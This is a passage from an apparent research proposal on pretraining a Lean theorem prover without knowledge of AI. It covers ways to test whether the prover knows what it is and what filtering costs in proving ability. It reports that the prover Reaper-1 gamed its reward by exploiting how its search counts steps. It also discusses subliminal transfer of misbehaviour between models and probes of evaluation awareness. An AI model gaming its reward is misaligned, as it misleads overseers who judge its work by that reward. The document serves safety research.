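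A third option is to train a clean translator on filtered text, but its quality would be a concern. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of the unsolved problems in an existing collection and found that over 80% were mistranslated. Their own translator handled 228 of 300 test problems correctly, compared with 161 for an earlier one. But they began its training with 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4 and the model's reasoning for them, and a clean translator couldn't be trained on either.

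### Proofs copied from a stronger model

Developers often begin training a new prover on proofs from a stronger one. Lin and colleagues collected their first proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose larger version has 671 billion parameters. Their 8-billion-parameter model eventually scored 84.6% on MiniF2F, compared with 82.4% for that larger version.

Copied work then passes from one project to the next. Leang and colleagues used Goedel's translator and prover to create their own training examples, so their prover indirectly learned from both Claude and DeepSeek. *OProver* (2026) describes a collection of 6.86 million Lean-checked proofs, many of them produced by existing provers. Lean checks only the proof, not the English reasoning that often comes with it, where a model might mention its training or its lack of a calculator.

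Researchers could keep the copied Lean code and delete the reasoning. Leang and colleagues already do this when an example is too long for their prover to read in full, and find that it works better than truncating or discarding the example. But a prover trained only on bare proofs might never learn to reason at length in words, and *Seed-Prover* reports that provers that reason this way substantially outperform those that work tactic by tactic.

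The cleanest replacement is the prover's own search, as in NanoProof, and its main drawback is the compute it needs. Reaper-1 needed the equivalent of 60 days on a single A100 graphics processor to improve from 62.3% to 79.9% through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had already trained it on some AI-written proofs, so a completely clean prover might need longer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

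Deleting the English might not be enough if harmless-looking data generated by a model can carry that model's traits. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, then had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. In other experiments, misaligned models passed on some of their misbehaviour to models trained on their correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems.

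The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to a Qwen model. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument explains why this matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any given input, let J be the table of numbers (the Jacobian) that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

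d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

Because a square cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different table, and the overlap can be positive or negative. The argument covers only small changes, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives ordinary fine-tuning.

A filtered prover that started from its own random weights should therefore be safe from this effect when it trains on DeepSeek's bare Lean proofs. It is more likely to pick up traits from its unfiltered twin, because researchers would normally start both from the same random weights for a fair comparison, and traits can pass between models that start this way. Pretraining on different text might make the twins too different for this to happen, but nobody appears to have tested it. Researchers should store each twin's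 successful proofs separately and never train one twin on the other's. Each twin then has to do its own search, which takes more compute.

It's also unclear whether a teacher model can pass on factual knowledge this way. Cloud, Le and colleagues mostly studied preferences and misbehaviour, though they also showed that a small network could learn to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's responses to random noise. Recognising digits is very different from knowing that language models exist.

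### Lean's error messages

NanoProof can work without Lean's error messages, but provers that write whole proofs need them to revise their attempts. The messages refer to timeouts, unknown identifiers and failed attempts to synthesise something, all of which hint that a program is running.

With two rounds of revision, Goedel-Prover-V2's score rose from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F and from 44 to 57 solved problems on PutnamBench. Revision also came with a larger token limit, so the messages may not account for the whole gain. *Seed-Prover* reports that its model solved a problem from the 2022 olympiad within a budget equivalent to at most 256 drafts with revision, but needed a budget of 8,192 without it.

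Researchers could replace each of Lean's error messages with a code. Leang and colleagues sorted the errors into seven categories, such as type mismatches and unfinished goals, but used them to generate easier problems, not to guide revisions. *OProver* passes the raw text to the model on the grounds that categories would lose fine detail.

A compromise would keep most of that detail. Many Lean messages combine a fixed phrase with some mathematics, such as the type that Lean expected and the type it received. A program could replace the phrase with a code and keep the mathematics, so that an error about a natural number in place of an integer became "E4: expected ℤ, received ℕ". Someone would have to write rules for hundreds of messages and revise them when Lean changed. Messages that matched no rule would become a general failure code, and the prover would lose their details.

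### Instructions and tools

Provers that work as agents also receive instructions in English. A prompt that begins "You are an AI" would reintroduce information that the filtering removed, since a model can use facts in its prompt even if they were filtered out of its training data.

A fixed layout could replace the instructions, with one space for the goal, another for the previous attempt and a third for the coded result. The harness would control when the prover starts again or stops. The prover would be less flexible, because researchers could not explain a new task in plain English and would have to train it on examples of every new kind of input. A strong prover may use many kinds. The training prompts in *Seed-Prover* variously include hints and proofs in English, related lemmas, failed attempts and summaries of earlier work.

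Tools are harder to disguise. The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* can check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib and run Python programs. The software tier would require removing Python, so the prover would lose the numerical experiments it makes possible. Library search could stay, because it only needs to return theorems. Search seems particularly valuable in advanced mathematics, where the prover averaged about ten searches per attempt on a set of graduate-level problems, compared with one or two on Putnam problems.

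The search tool may itself be an AI model. Reaper-1 gets its theorems from a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. That model can select only statements already in Mathlib, so it is unlikely to reveal anything else. Researchers who still want to exclude it could replace it with one of Lean's rule-based search methods. When Wang and colleagues did this without retraining Reaper-1, its score fell from 79.9% to 75.8% with the better method and 67.6% with the other.

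### What the reward teaches

Some information reaches the prover without any text. Reaper-1's search counts each tactic as one step, however much work the tactic does, and favours proofs with fewer steps. During reinforcement learning, the median tactic grew from 19 to 66 characters and took more than three times as long to run. On problems the model could solve both before and after training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Wang and colleagues think the model became better at finding useful intermediate results but also exploited the way the search counts steps.

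A filtered prover could learn in the same way to pack more work into each tactic, without any concept of a program that counts them. No filter can prevent this kind of adaptation, because the prover learns it from which attempts succeed. Penalizing running time as well as steps, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would change what the prover adapts to.

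## Testing whether the trained prover is ignorant of what it is

Researchers have to test the trained model, because examining the filter can't show whether the prover learned the filtered-out facts from documents the filter missed or inferred them from the mathematics.

### Facts that no training document states

Language models can piece together a fact from clues scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". Each label stood for a famous city at least 2,000 kilometres from every known city in the data, and no training document said which one. When asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

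They also trained the model on inputs and outputs of functions with random names, and it could then write down most of the simpler functions, such as x + 14. When the functions had no names, it did poorly, though still better than the baseline. A filtered prover would be in a similar position, because its training text has no name for the prover itself that it could connect the clues to.

The prover would also have to make a harder inference than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, so the fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. A prover that had never encountered neural networks would first have to form the concept. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, so a stronger prover might manage such inferences.

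A description of its own kind can help a model to recognise itself. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always replied in German. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies appeared in German, and asked for its name. It could work out that it was Pangolin, but it mostly failed to recognise itself as either of the other two. Copies that had not been trained on the descriptions couldn't identify themselves. This is encouraging for filtering, but it also means that if the filter missed even a short page about how language models behave, that page could do a lot to help the prover recognise itself.

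Ordinary pretraining can produce unstated categories too. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed sentences about eight invented things into the pretraining text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some of the things shared properties, but no sentence grouped them. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it came to associate that property more strongly with the thing's closest relative than with the others. A prover might similarly group all the unnamed helpers that check long lists of cases in a few hours.

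Sobotka and colleagues found that this effect became weaker in larger models trained on the same data, perhaps because those models memorised the individual facts instead. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests the opposite, so it's unclear whether larger provers would infer more about computers.

Later training can add self-knowledge as well. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to choose risky gambles by training only a tiny add-on to one layer. The model described itself as a risk-taker in every test answer, although no training example had described it that way. It had already learned to answer questions about itself, which a prover would not have done, but the result is still a reason to test the prover again after reinforcement learning.

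### Why question-and-answer tests fail

The best-known test of a model's self-knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven task categories. Some questions ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. Others ask whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, or give instructions that a model can follow only if it knows facts about itself. All 16 models in the original study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

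If researchers asked a prover like NanoProof whether it was a language model, it would reply with a Lean tactic, because it writes nothing else after fine-tuning. A twin trained on unfiltered text would do the same, even though its training text discussed AI. The test therefore can't detect knowledge of AI in either prover.

Researchers could instead question a copy saved after pretraining, when the model can still continue English prose. But at that stage, the word "I" in its output doesn't refer to the model. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced self-descriptions through the training of two families of open models. Chatbots' stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished models largely reverted to their earlier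 behaviour.

A model can also know about AI without applying that knowledge to itself. Šekrst asked a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, an open language model, to write its own diary, and it described a typical human day. When the prompt asked for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries were in the style of an AI. So if a filtered prover described itself as a person, that would be very weak evidence that it knew nothing about AI.

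Testing for knowledge of AI in general makes more sense, because a prover with no concept of a trained model can't know that it is one. This standard is stricter than the experiment needs, since a prover might know that language models exist without realising that it is one, but researchers can apply it without asking the prover about itself. For the software tier, they would also test for knowledge of computers.

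### Surprise at passages about AI

The cheapest test measures how well the pretrained copy predicts text about AI. For each token in a passage, the researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The sum is the model's loss in nats, a unit of information. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and dividing by the passage's length makes passages comparable:

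bits per byte = loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

If a 200-byte passage has a loss of 140 nats, the result is 140 ÷ (0.693 × 200), or about 1.01 bits per byte. An ordinary English letter takes one byte.

A high score could simply mean that the model is bad at predicting prose. Researchers therefore need control passages of the same length and style on subjects that both provers have read about, such as an encyclopedia entry on the heart to match one on neural networks. These invented scores show the comparison:

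| Model | AI passages | Control passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered prover | 1.38 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| Unfiltered twin | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.04 |

The AI passages are only slightly harder than the controls for the twin, so they are a fair test of knowledge about AI. They are much harder for the filtered prover, as intended.

Luo and colleagues used this measure on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. In their models trained on old text, surprise rose for events after the cutoff dates, while in a modern model it stayed roughly flat. However, they concluded that the measure can't rule out leaks. An average over many passages can hide a few well-learned facts, and modern vocabulary may raise a model's surprise even where the model could follow the idea.

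Shilov and colleagues addressed the vocabulary problem by training a small correction for each token before measuring the loss. The correction raises the probability of words the model rarely produces, without teaching it what they mean. They also checked that a high average loss didn't come from a few extremely unlikely tokens. If a filtered prover's high loss disappeared after such a correction, the original test would have wrongly classified it as ignorant.

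The twin shows how a model with plenty of knowledge scores, but researchers also need to know how a model scores after a small leak. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models with increasing amounts of the unwanted text, then used their losses to express another model's knowledge as an equivalent number of tokens of that text. For the prover, researchers could drop every document that contained even one suspicious term and train one model, the clean reference, on what remained. Other copies would get an extra 1 million or 10 million tokens about AI. The filtered prover would pass if its score were close to the clean reference's and clearly worse than that of the copy with 1 million extra tokens. At NanoProof's size, these extra training runs should be affordable.

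The clean reference mainly helps to detect missed documents. Its corpus would still contain the mathematical clues from which a model might infer that computers exist, so the reference could make the same inferences as the filtered prover. A model trained on text from before 1931 would have fewer such clues and could serve as a second reference, though an imperfect one, as talkie's leaks show.

### Completion and recall

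The next test is for knowledge of individual facts. Researchers give the pretrained copy the start of a sentence, such as "A language model learns by predicting the next", and compare the probabilities it assigns to correct and incorrect endings. They can also have it continue freely and check the result for facts that weren't in the prompt. The prompts should cover the facts a model would need to reason about its training and deployment.

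The filtered prover passes if it does no better than the clean reference on the same items. Chance is the wrong standard because a model can beat it without knowing the answers. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where random guessing would give 0.5. A model whose training text ended before most of the dates still reached 0.64, apparently because it associated some dates and periods with growth. A filtered prover might similarly choose the right ending because that ending is the most natural English.

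As with the models trained on old text, the greater danger is that the prover recalls too little for the questions to reveal a leak. Luo and colleagues tested TimeCapsuleLLM, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on text from 1800 to 1875. It showed no knowledge of later events, but under their strict criterion it also failed every question about events before its cutoff. NanoProof is about the same size, so researchers must include questions about mathematics that was in both provers' training text. They should discard the test if either prover does badly on those questions, or if the unfiltered twin can't complete the sentences about AI.

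Teaching the models to answer questions can make the test more sensitive. Before its developers trained it to follow instructions, talkie answered only 2.9% of the questions about earlier events correctly, less than a tenth of its later score. Researchers could fine-tune copies of both provers on mathematical questions and answers from the filtered corpus, then ask those copies about AI.

The prompts must not supply the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on the answers to a biology test and used that copy to find a short string of tokens to put before each question. This string raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the original had never trained on the answers. Examples in the prompt should therefore be about mathematics only.

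### Looking for the concept inside the model

A model might represent a concept internally without expressing it in words. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple recipe, which researchers could adapt by calculating

direction = average activity on AI passages − average activity on control passages

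They would then measure how strongly the model's internal activity on a new passage points in this direction. The finished prover no longer writes English, so the first two tests are not useful on it, but a probe can be.

A probe can succeed by learning something that the model doesn't represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second probe, the control, on random labels, with each word always keeping the same label. The control probe can do well only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. If the real probe scores 90% and the control probe 84%, the selectivity is only 6 percentage points, and the 90% is little evidence that the model represents what the probe was trained to detect.

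Even a selective probe might only detect a difference in vocabulary. Passages about AI contain different words from passages about the heart, and any language model has to represent words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, probes could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts in every model examined, including models that had only been pretrained. Random probes did not explain this result, but test questions also look different from users' messages, so the probes may have detected a style of writing rather than an understanding of tests.

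To reduce this problem, researchers could train each model's probe on passages about chatbots and test it on passages about image-recognition systems that share no technical terms with the first set. The unfiltered twin should represent both as kinds of AI, so its probe should work on the new passages. The filtered prover would pass if its probe did no better on the new passages than a classifier that only counts words.

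Sobotka and colleagues grouped their invented things by the similarity of a model's internal activity. For one model with a billion parameters, this recovered the whole hidden family tree, but only after the model had trained on the facts. Researchers could use the same method to check whether terms for different kinds of AI form a group in the twin but not in the filtered prover.

If a probe finds no self-knowledge in the trained prover, that is only weak evidence that the prover has none. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a probe for detecting whether a model has trained on particular test questions, with careful corrections for differences in the text. The probe found nothing even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on those questions. The information may be absent from those models, or it may take a form that a simple probe can't detect.

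Finding a signal doesn't show that the model uses it, either. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes found a strong difference between test prompts and real ones, but adding the probe's direction to the activity of three models barely changed their behaviour. A positive result on the filtered prover would therefore need to be followed by a similar intervention, to test whether the concept affects anything, and by a search of the corpus for the concept's source.

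### Retraining on a little text about AI

The last test measures how quickly the prover learns about AI. Researchers train a copy of it on a mixture of AI text and mathematics and repeatedly measure its bits per byte on AI passages it hasn't seen. They do the same with the clean reference. If the filtered prover already had hidden knowledge of AI, it should catch up with the unfiltered twin unusually quickly.

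Shilov and colleagues applied this test to models from which they had tried to remove biology. The table shows how much biology text each needed to predict such passages as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Training a finished model to suppress its knowledge | 13 million |
| Deleting biology articles before training | 85 million |
| Also deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |

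Models with suppressed knowledge recovered it far sooner than the filtered models could learn the subject. This fits *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models also resisted retraining. But the two filters gave similar results, even though the weaker one kept all the biology in the medical and chemistry articles. The test can clearly expose hidden knowledge but may miss a modest leak through the filter.

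The prover passes if it needs about as much AI text as the clean reference. If the reference needed 20 million tokens, a result of 19 million for the filtered prover would be reassuring, while 5 million would suggest that the prover already knew a good deal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that developers have tried to make forget something, requiring them to behave like a model retrained without the data. The reference must have had the same amount of pretraining as the prover, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models with more general pretraining generalised better from new facts.

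The retraining can itself teach the answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some questions from a set about fictional authors that was written after the model's release. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about those authors. The questions evidently had patterns that helped it guess. Without a reference model, researchers might have mistaken this improvement for hidden knowledge. Comparing both models on free completions as well as multiple-choice questions would make that mistake less likely.

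The prover could falsely pass if both models spent most of the retraining learning the vocabulary and style of AI writing, since this would hide a small head start in knowledge. Researchers could check for this by retraining the copies that received known amounts of AI text, which should learn faster than the clean reference. They could also train a copy of the unfiltered twin to suppress what it knows about AI, then retrain it. If its knowledge doesn't return quickly, the test can't detect hidden knowledge.

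### Predicting its own success

Functional self-monitoring needs a separate test because filtering should leave it intact. Current provers do not always monitor themselves well. *MathAdv* (2026) finds that some failed proofs repeat steps without making progress, and suggests that provers need to get better at recognising whether a step helps.

NanoProof estimates how much of a proof remains. Researchers could record this estimate at the start of each search and check whether low estimates predict which theorems it proves. But even if they do, this might only show that NanoProof can recognise easy theorems. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots, whose descriptions of themselves are mostly true of any typical model.

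Researchers can use the twin to separate the two abilities. If the filtered prover's estimates predict its own successes better than they predict the twin's on the same theorems, the estimates must reflect something particular to the filtered prover as well as the difficulty of the theorems. Researchers should also check whether the twin's estimates predict the twin's successes better than the filtered prover's, in case one prover's results are simply easier to predict. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that language models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can.

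Neither result would be evidence about whether the prover knows what it is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one model's mechanism for judging whether it knew about something seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieved the facts. But if the filtered prover were much worse than its twin at predicting its own success, the filter might have accidentally damaged self-monitoring. That would make it harder to attribute a difference in proving ability to missing facts about AI.

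### When to call the prover ignorant

Before testing the filtered prover, researchers should set the pass marks using the clean reference, the copies with added AI text and the unfiltered twin. A test counts only if it detects knowledge of AI in the twin and in at least one of the copies. The smallest leak the tests can detect limits what a pass shows. If they can reliably detect 1 million tokens of AI text but not 100,000, a pass means the prover probably knows less about AI than a model that read 1 million tokens of it.

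The results shouldn't be averaged, because one clear failure matters more than several passes. If the prover can repeatedly explain that language models learn from text, and the clean reference can't, the prover isn't ignorant, even if it assigns low probability to other passages about AI. A positive probe result alone is weaker evidence, since the probe may have picked up vocabulary or a signal the prover never uses.

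If the prover fails a test, researchers can search the corpus for the source of the knowledge, improve the filter and train again. They should hold back some test passages until the end. Otherwise they might remove only the facts that the tests cover, and the next prover would pass without being much more ignorant.

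## The loss in proving ability to expect

The filtered prover may pass the tests for ignorance but prove fewer theorems than the unfiltered one. This could happen even if self-knowledge is useless for proving, because the filter also removes mathematics and code. Before training either model, researchers therefore need to forecast how much the loss of mathematics and the loss of code should each reduce the number of theorems proved. A reduction much larger than the forecast would be a reason to investigate whether self-knowledge helps with proving.

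### Where a deficit could come from

| Cause | What the filtered prover lacks | When it separates the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | Amount of training text | Only if researchers don't replace what they delete |
| Lost mathematics | Theorems and methods that the filter deletes along with unwanted text | In every tier, and more in the stricter ones |
| Lost code | Practice with exact notation and step-by-step procedures | From the software tier on |
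| Lost help | Proofs, translations and tools from stronger models | Only if the unfiltered twin receives this help |
| Lost self-knowledge | Facts about what it is | In every tier |

Only the loss in proving ability caused by missing self-knowledge bears on the claim that strong proving needs it. The losses from removing different kinds of text may not simply add up, since a prover that has never read a program might also learn less from a paper that sets out its method like a program.

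The loss from missing tokens is the easiest to prevent, because researchers can add or repeat text. A little repetition should do almost no harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research in which repeated text lost much of its value only after about four passes.

Help from stronger models is harder to replace, because so much current work uses it. For example, in *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 to shorten Lean proofs, using 145,000 proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2 had written. If both twins do without such help, it can't cause a gap between them, but both will fall further behind the best provers. Gu and colleagues found that training on shortened proofs gave about 2% better results on MiniF2F than training on the originals. Some of that benefit is available without a stronger model, since NanoProof already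 prunes its own proofs with a simple program.

### A general model trained without text about AI

The closest existing experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining*, where Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text, a stage called midtraining. For the filtered model, they deleted every document that matched a list of terms. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text, which they replaced by repeating documents they had kept.

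The filter deleted any document that contained one of 151 general AI terms, such as "LLM" and "transformer", or the name of one of 32 fictional machines, 29 AI safety organisations or 9 AI companies. Another 128 terms for intelligent entities, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word from a second group. That group had 172 verbs, 112 adjectives, 19 nouns and 33 terms for existential risk, including "kills", "dangerous" and "extinction".

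Tice and colleagues wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI misalignment or of other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. They accepted many false alarms to do this and consider the list too crude for commercial training.

The list would certainly be too crude for filtering mathematics. One of its entities is "autonomous system", which in mathematics means a set of differential equations whose rules don't change over time. Biologists use such equations to study whether a species will die out, so a paper on predators and prey could contain both "autonomous system" and "extinction", and filtering with the list would remove it.

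The filtered model nevertheless did almost as well as the unfiltered one. These are the scores after both had received the same post-training:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.65 |
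| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | Handling letters and spelling | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The largest drop was in spelling, which has no obvious connection with AI, so it may well be chance. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds to find out how much scores vary. The GSM8K scores were equal, but the test has only 1,319 problems, so sampling error alone gives the difference between them a margin of about 3.6 percentage points either way.

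Both models also failed most school mathematics problems, while OLMo 3, a newer open model of similar size, scored 0.86 on GSM8K in the same study. A loss that affects only harder reasoning might not show up in models this weak, and the study didn't test theorem proving.

A more serious limitation for this question is that the filtered model still knew about AI. The researchers meant to leave basic knowledge of AI in place, and they didn't filter the post-training data. That data included 302,406 conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection, so the filtered model had trained on many examples of AI assistants' replies before the tests. Both models also trained on about 270,000 mathematics examples in post-training, which may have evened out a difference left by pretraining.

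The study is therefore good evidence that deleting a tenth of a general corpus, including most discussion of AI, does little harm to a model's elementary mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model that doesn't know what it is can reason as well as one that does.

### What code contributes

The software tier removes far more than discussion of AI, and researchers disagree about whether code helps a model with mathematics. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without standalone programs, using more of everything else to keep the amount of training the same. Removing the programs raised their five-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 45.1 to 46.6, while removing the mathematics instead lowered it to 26.7. Three other models in the comparison showed the same pattern.

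The averages combine benchmarks with opposite results. Without code, all four models did better on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but worse on the harder OlympiadBench. The five-billion-parameter model's OlympiadBench score, for example, fell from 15.6 to 12.9. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that code greatly lowered their main model's score on OlympiadBench. It is therefore unclear how code affects performance on the problems that most resemble a prover's work.

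Zhao and colleagues also kept text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They suspect this mixed text accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning that other researchers credit to code. The software tier would remove this text too, or at least the code in it, so it could do more damage than their experiment suggests.

Several studies of smaller or partly trained models favour code:

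- *DeepSeekMath* (2024) concluded that training on code improved mathematical reasoning in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the model couldn't run programs. The order mattered. Training on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics gave 21.9% on GSM8K, while mixing the two gave 17.6%.
- In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), researchers left out one dataset at a time when training small models. Leaving out a large collection of code made the models worse at predicting mathematical text as well as code.
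- In *MathCoder2* (2024), adding programs that carried out mathematical reasoning improved the further training of an eight-billion-parameter model. Deleting off-topic pages, including some on software testing and web development, had no obvious effect.

The last result suggests that the software tier would delete both instructions for building a website, which a prover can probably do without, and short programs that work through the cases of a problem. These programs are more like proofs, and losing many of them might make the prover weaker.

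The loss also depends on what text replaces the code. In the proposed experiment, researchers would replace it with more mathematics, so the best guide is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, although their replacement text also covered other subjects. That experiment suggests a small gain or a small loss.

The same study also describes a promising substitute for code. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then ran it on their mathematical corpus. It picked out long solutions with clearly separated steps, often indented like a program. Replacing some of the other mathematics with these solutions raised the average mathematics score by 17.56% in relative terms, although scores on easy problems fell slightly.

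A code detector applied to mathematical text could delete these solutions, and the filtered prover would then lose some of the most useful mathematics in the corpus. Researchers should check by hand what the detector removes, especially from pages with no recognisable programming language.

### Web text as preparation for proving

The studies so far mostly measured answers to mathematical questions. An older experiment measured proofs. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built GPT-f, an early language-model prover at OpenAI. It worked in Metamath, a proof language in which every step substitutes expressions into an axiom or an earlier theorem. They trained versions with different kinds of pretraining, then trained them all on Metamath proofs. The table shows the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each version proved:

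| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| General web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| General web text, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| General web text, then mathematics and code | 34.79% | 42.56% |

For the larger model, general web text supplied 8 of the 11 points gained. This text dates from 2020 or earlier, so it contained nothing about ChatGPT and presumably very little about language models. Descriptive self-knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-f's improvement from it. But the text would have contained plenty about computers, so material in the software tier may have contributed.

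After training on general web text, further training on code added about 2 points, and further training on a mixture of equal parts code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from a mathematics forum added about 3. Polu and Sutskever didn't test mathematics without code, so their results don't show whether the code in the mixture helped. They thought much of what the model carried over was probably shallow knowledge of syntax, though the mixture's advantage over code alone suggested that some of it went deeper.

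Many later provers start from general language models, which makes it hard to trace their ability to any one kind of text. For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka used GPT-f's method of having one network both propose steps and judge goals. But NanoProof's pretraining text mixed mathematics with code, so we can't tell from its score which kind of text its ability came from either.

In GPT-f's results, the best pretraining added about 6 points to the small model and 11 to the large one. If larger models gain more from pretraining text, they may also lose more when researchers remove some of it.

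### Whether larger models lose more

Mohri and colleagues found something similar for general text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the full sample, after enough passes through it. Even documents with their words in random order helped, presumably because a large model could still learn which words tend to appear together.

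A large prover might likewise learn something useful from pages that look worthless, such as a software manual with a few formulas. But the effect appears only when compute is very large relative to the available text. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the unfiltered version would start to give better results than training on a standard filtered one at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. NanoProof's pretraining and fine-tuning together took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

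*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar trend at more ordinary scales. Keeping the top 3% of documents worked best at 10²⁰ operations, rising to the top 30% at 10²³. By contrast, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise in the results. In either case, strict selection did not hurt performance at NanoProof's scale.

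All these studies used filters that ranked text by quality or by similarity to a target, and often deleted most of it. The proposed experiment would instead delete text about particular subjects, probably a much smaller share. A prover of NanoProof's size also needs only a fraction of the mathematical web text available, so it doesn't need to train on poor pages. A prover near the frontier could run short of clean mathematical text, and might then lose more proving ability than a small experiment would suggest.

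### Converting a deficit into compute

A deficit of 3 percentage points is hard to interpret, because it may be trivial on one benchmark and expensive to close on another. Researchers can instead ask how much more compute the filtered prover would need to catch up. If each doubling of compute adds a known number of points, then

compute factor = 2^(deficit ÷ points gained per doubling)

Suppose that doubling compute adds 6 points. A 3-point deficit is then worth half a doubling, so the filtered prover would need 2^(3 ÷ 6), or about 1.4, times as much compute to match its twin. If the true deficit could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, that factor could be from 1.1 to 1.8.

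The formula also gives the expected loss from missing tokens. In the earlier example, a filter with 99% recall removed 1.44 billion of 10 billion tokens. If researchers trained on the remaining 8.56 billion without replacing the removed tokens, the prover would receive about 0.22 of a doubling less training. At 6 points per doubling, it would lose about 1.3 points, which researchers could easily mistake for an effect of lost self-knowledge.

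The number of points per doubling has to come from measurements close to the scores in question, because it usually shrinks as a prover improves. Polu and Sutskever doubled the number of attempts that GPT-f made at each theorem:

| Attempts per theorem | Theorems proved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.90% | |
| 4 | 47.29% | 4.4 points |
| 8 | 51.26% | 4.0 points |
| 16 | 54.05% | 2.8 points |
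| 32 | 56.50% | 2.5 points |

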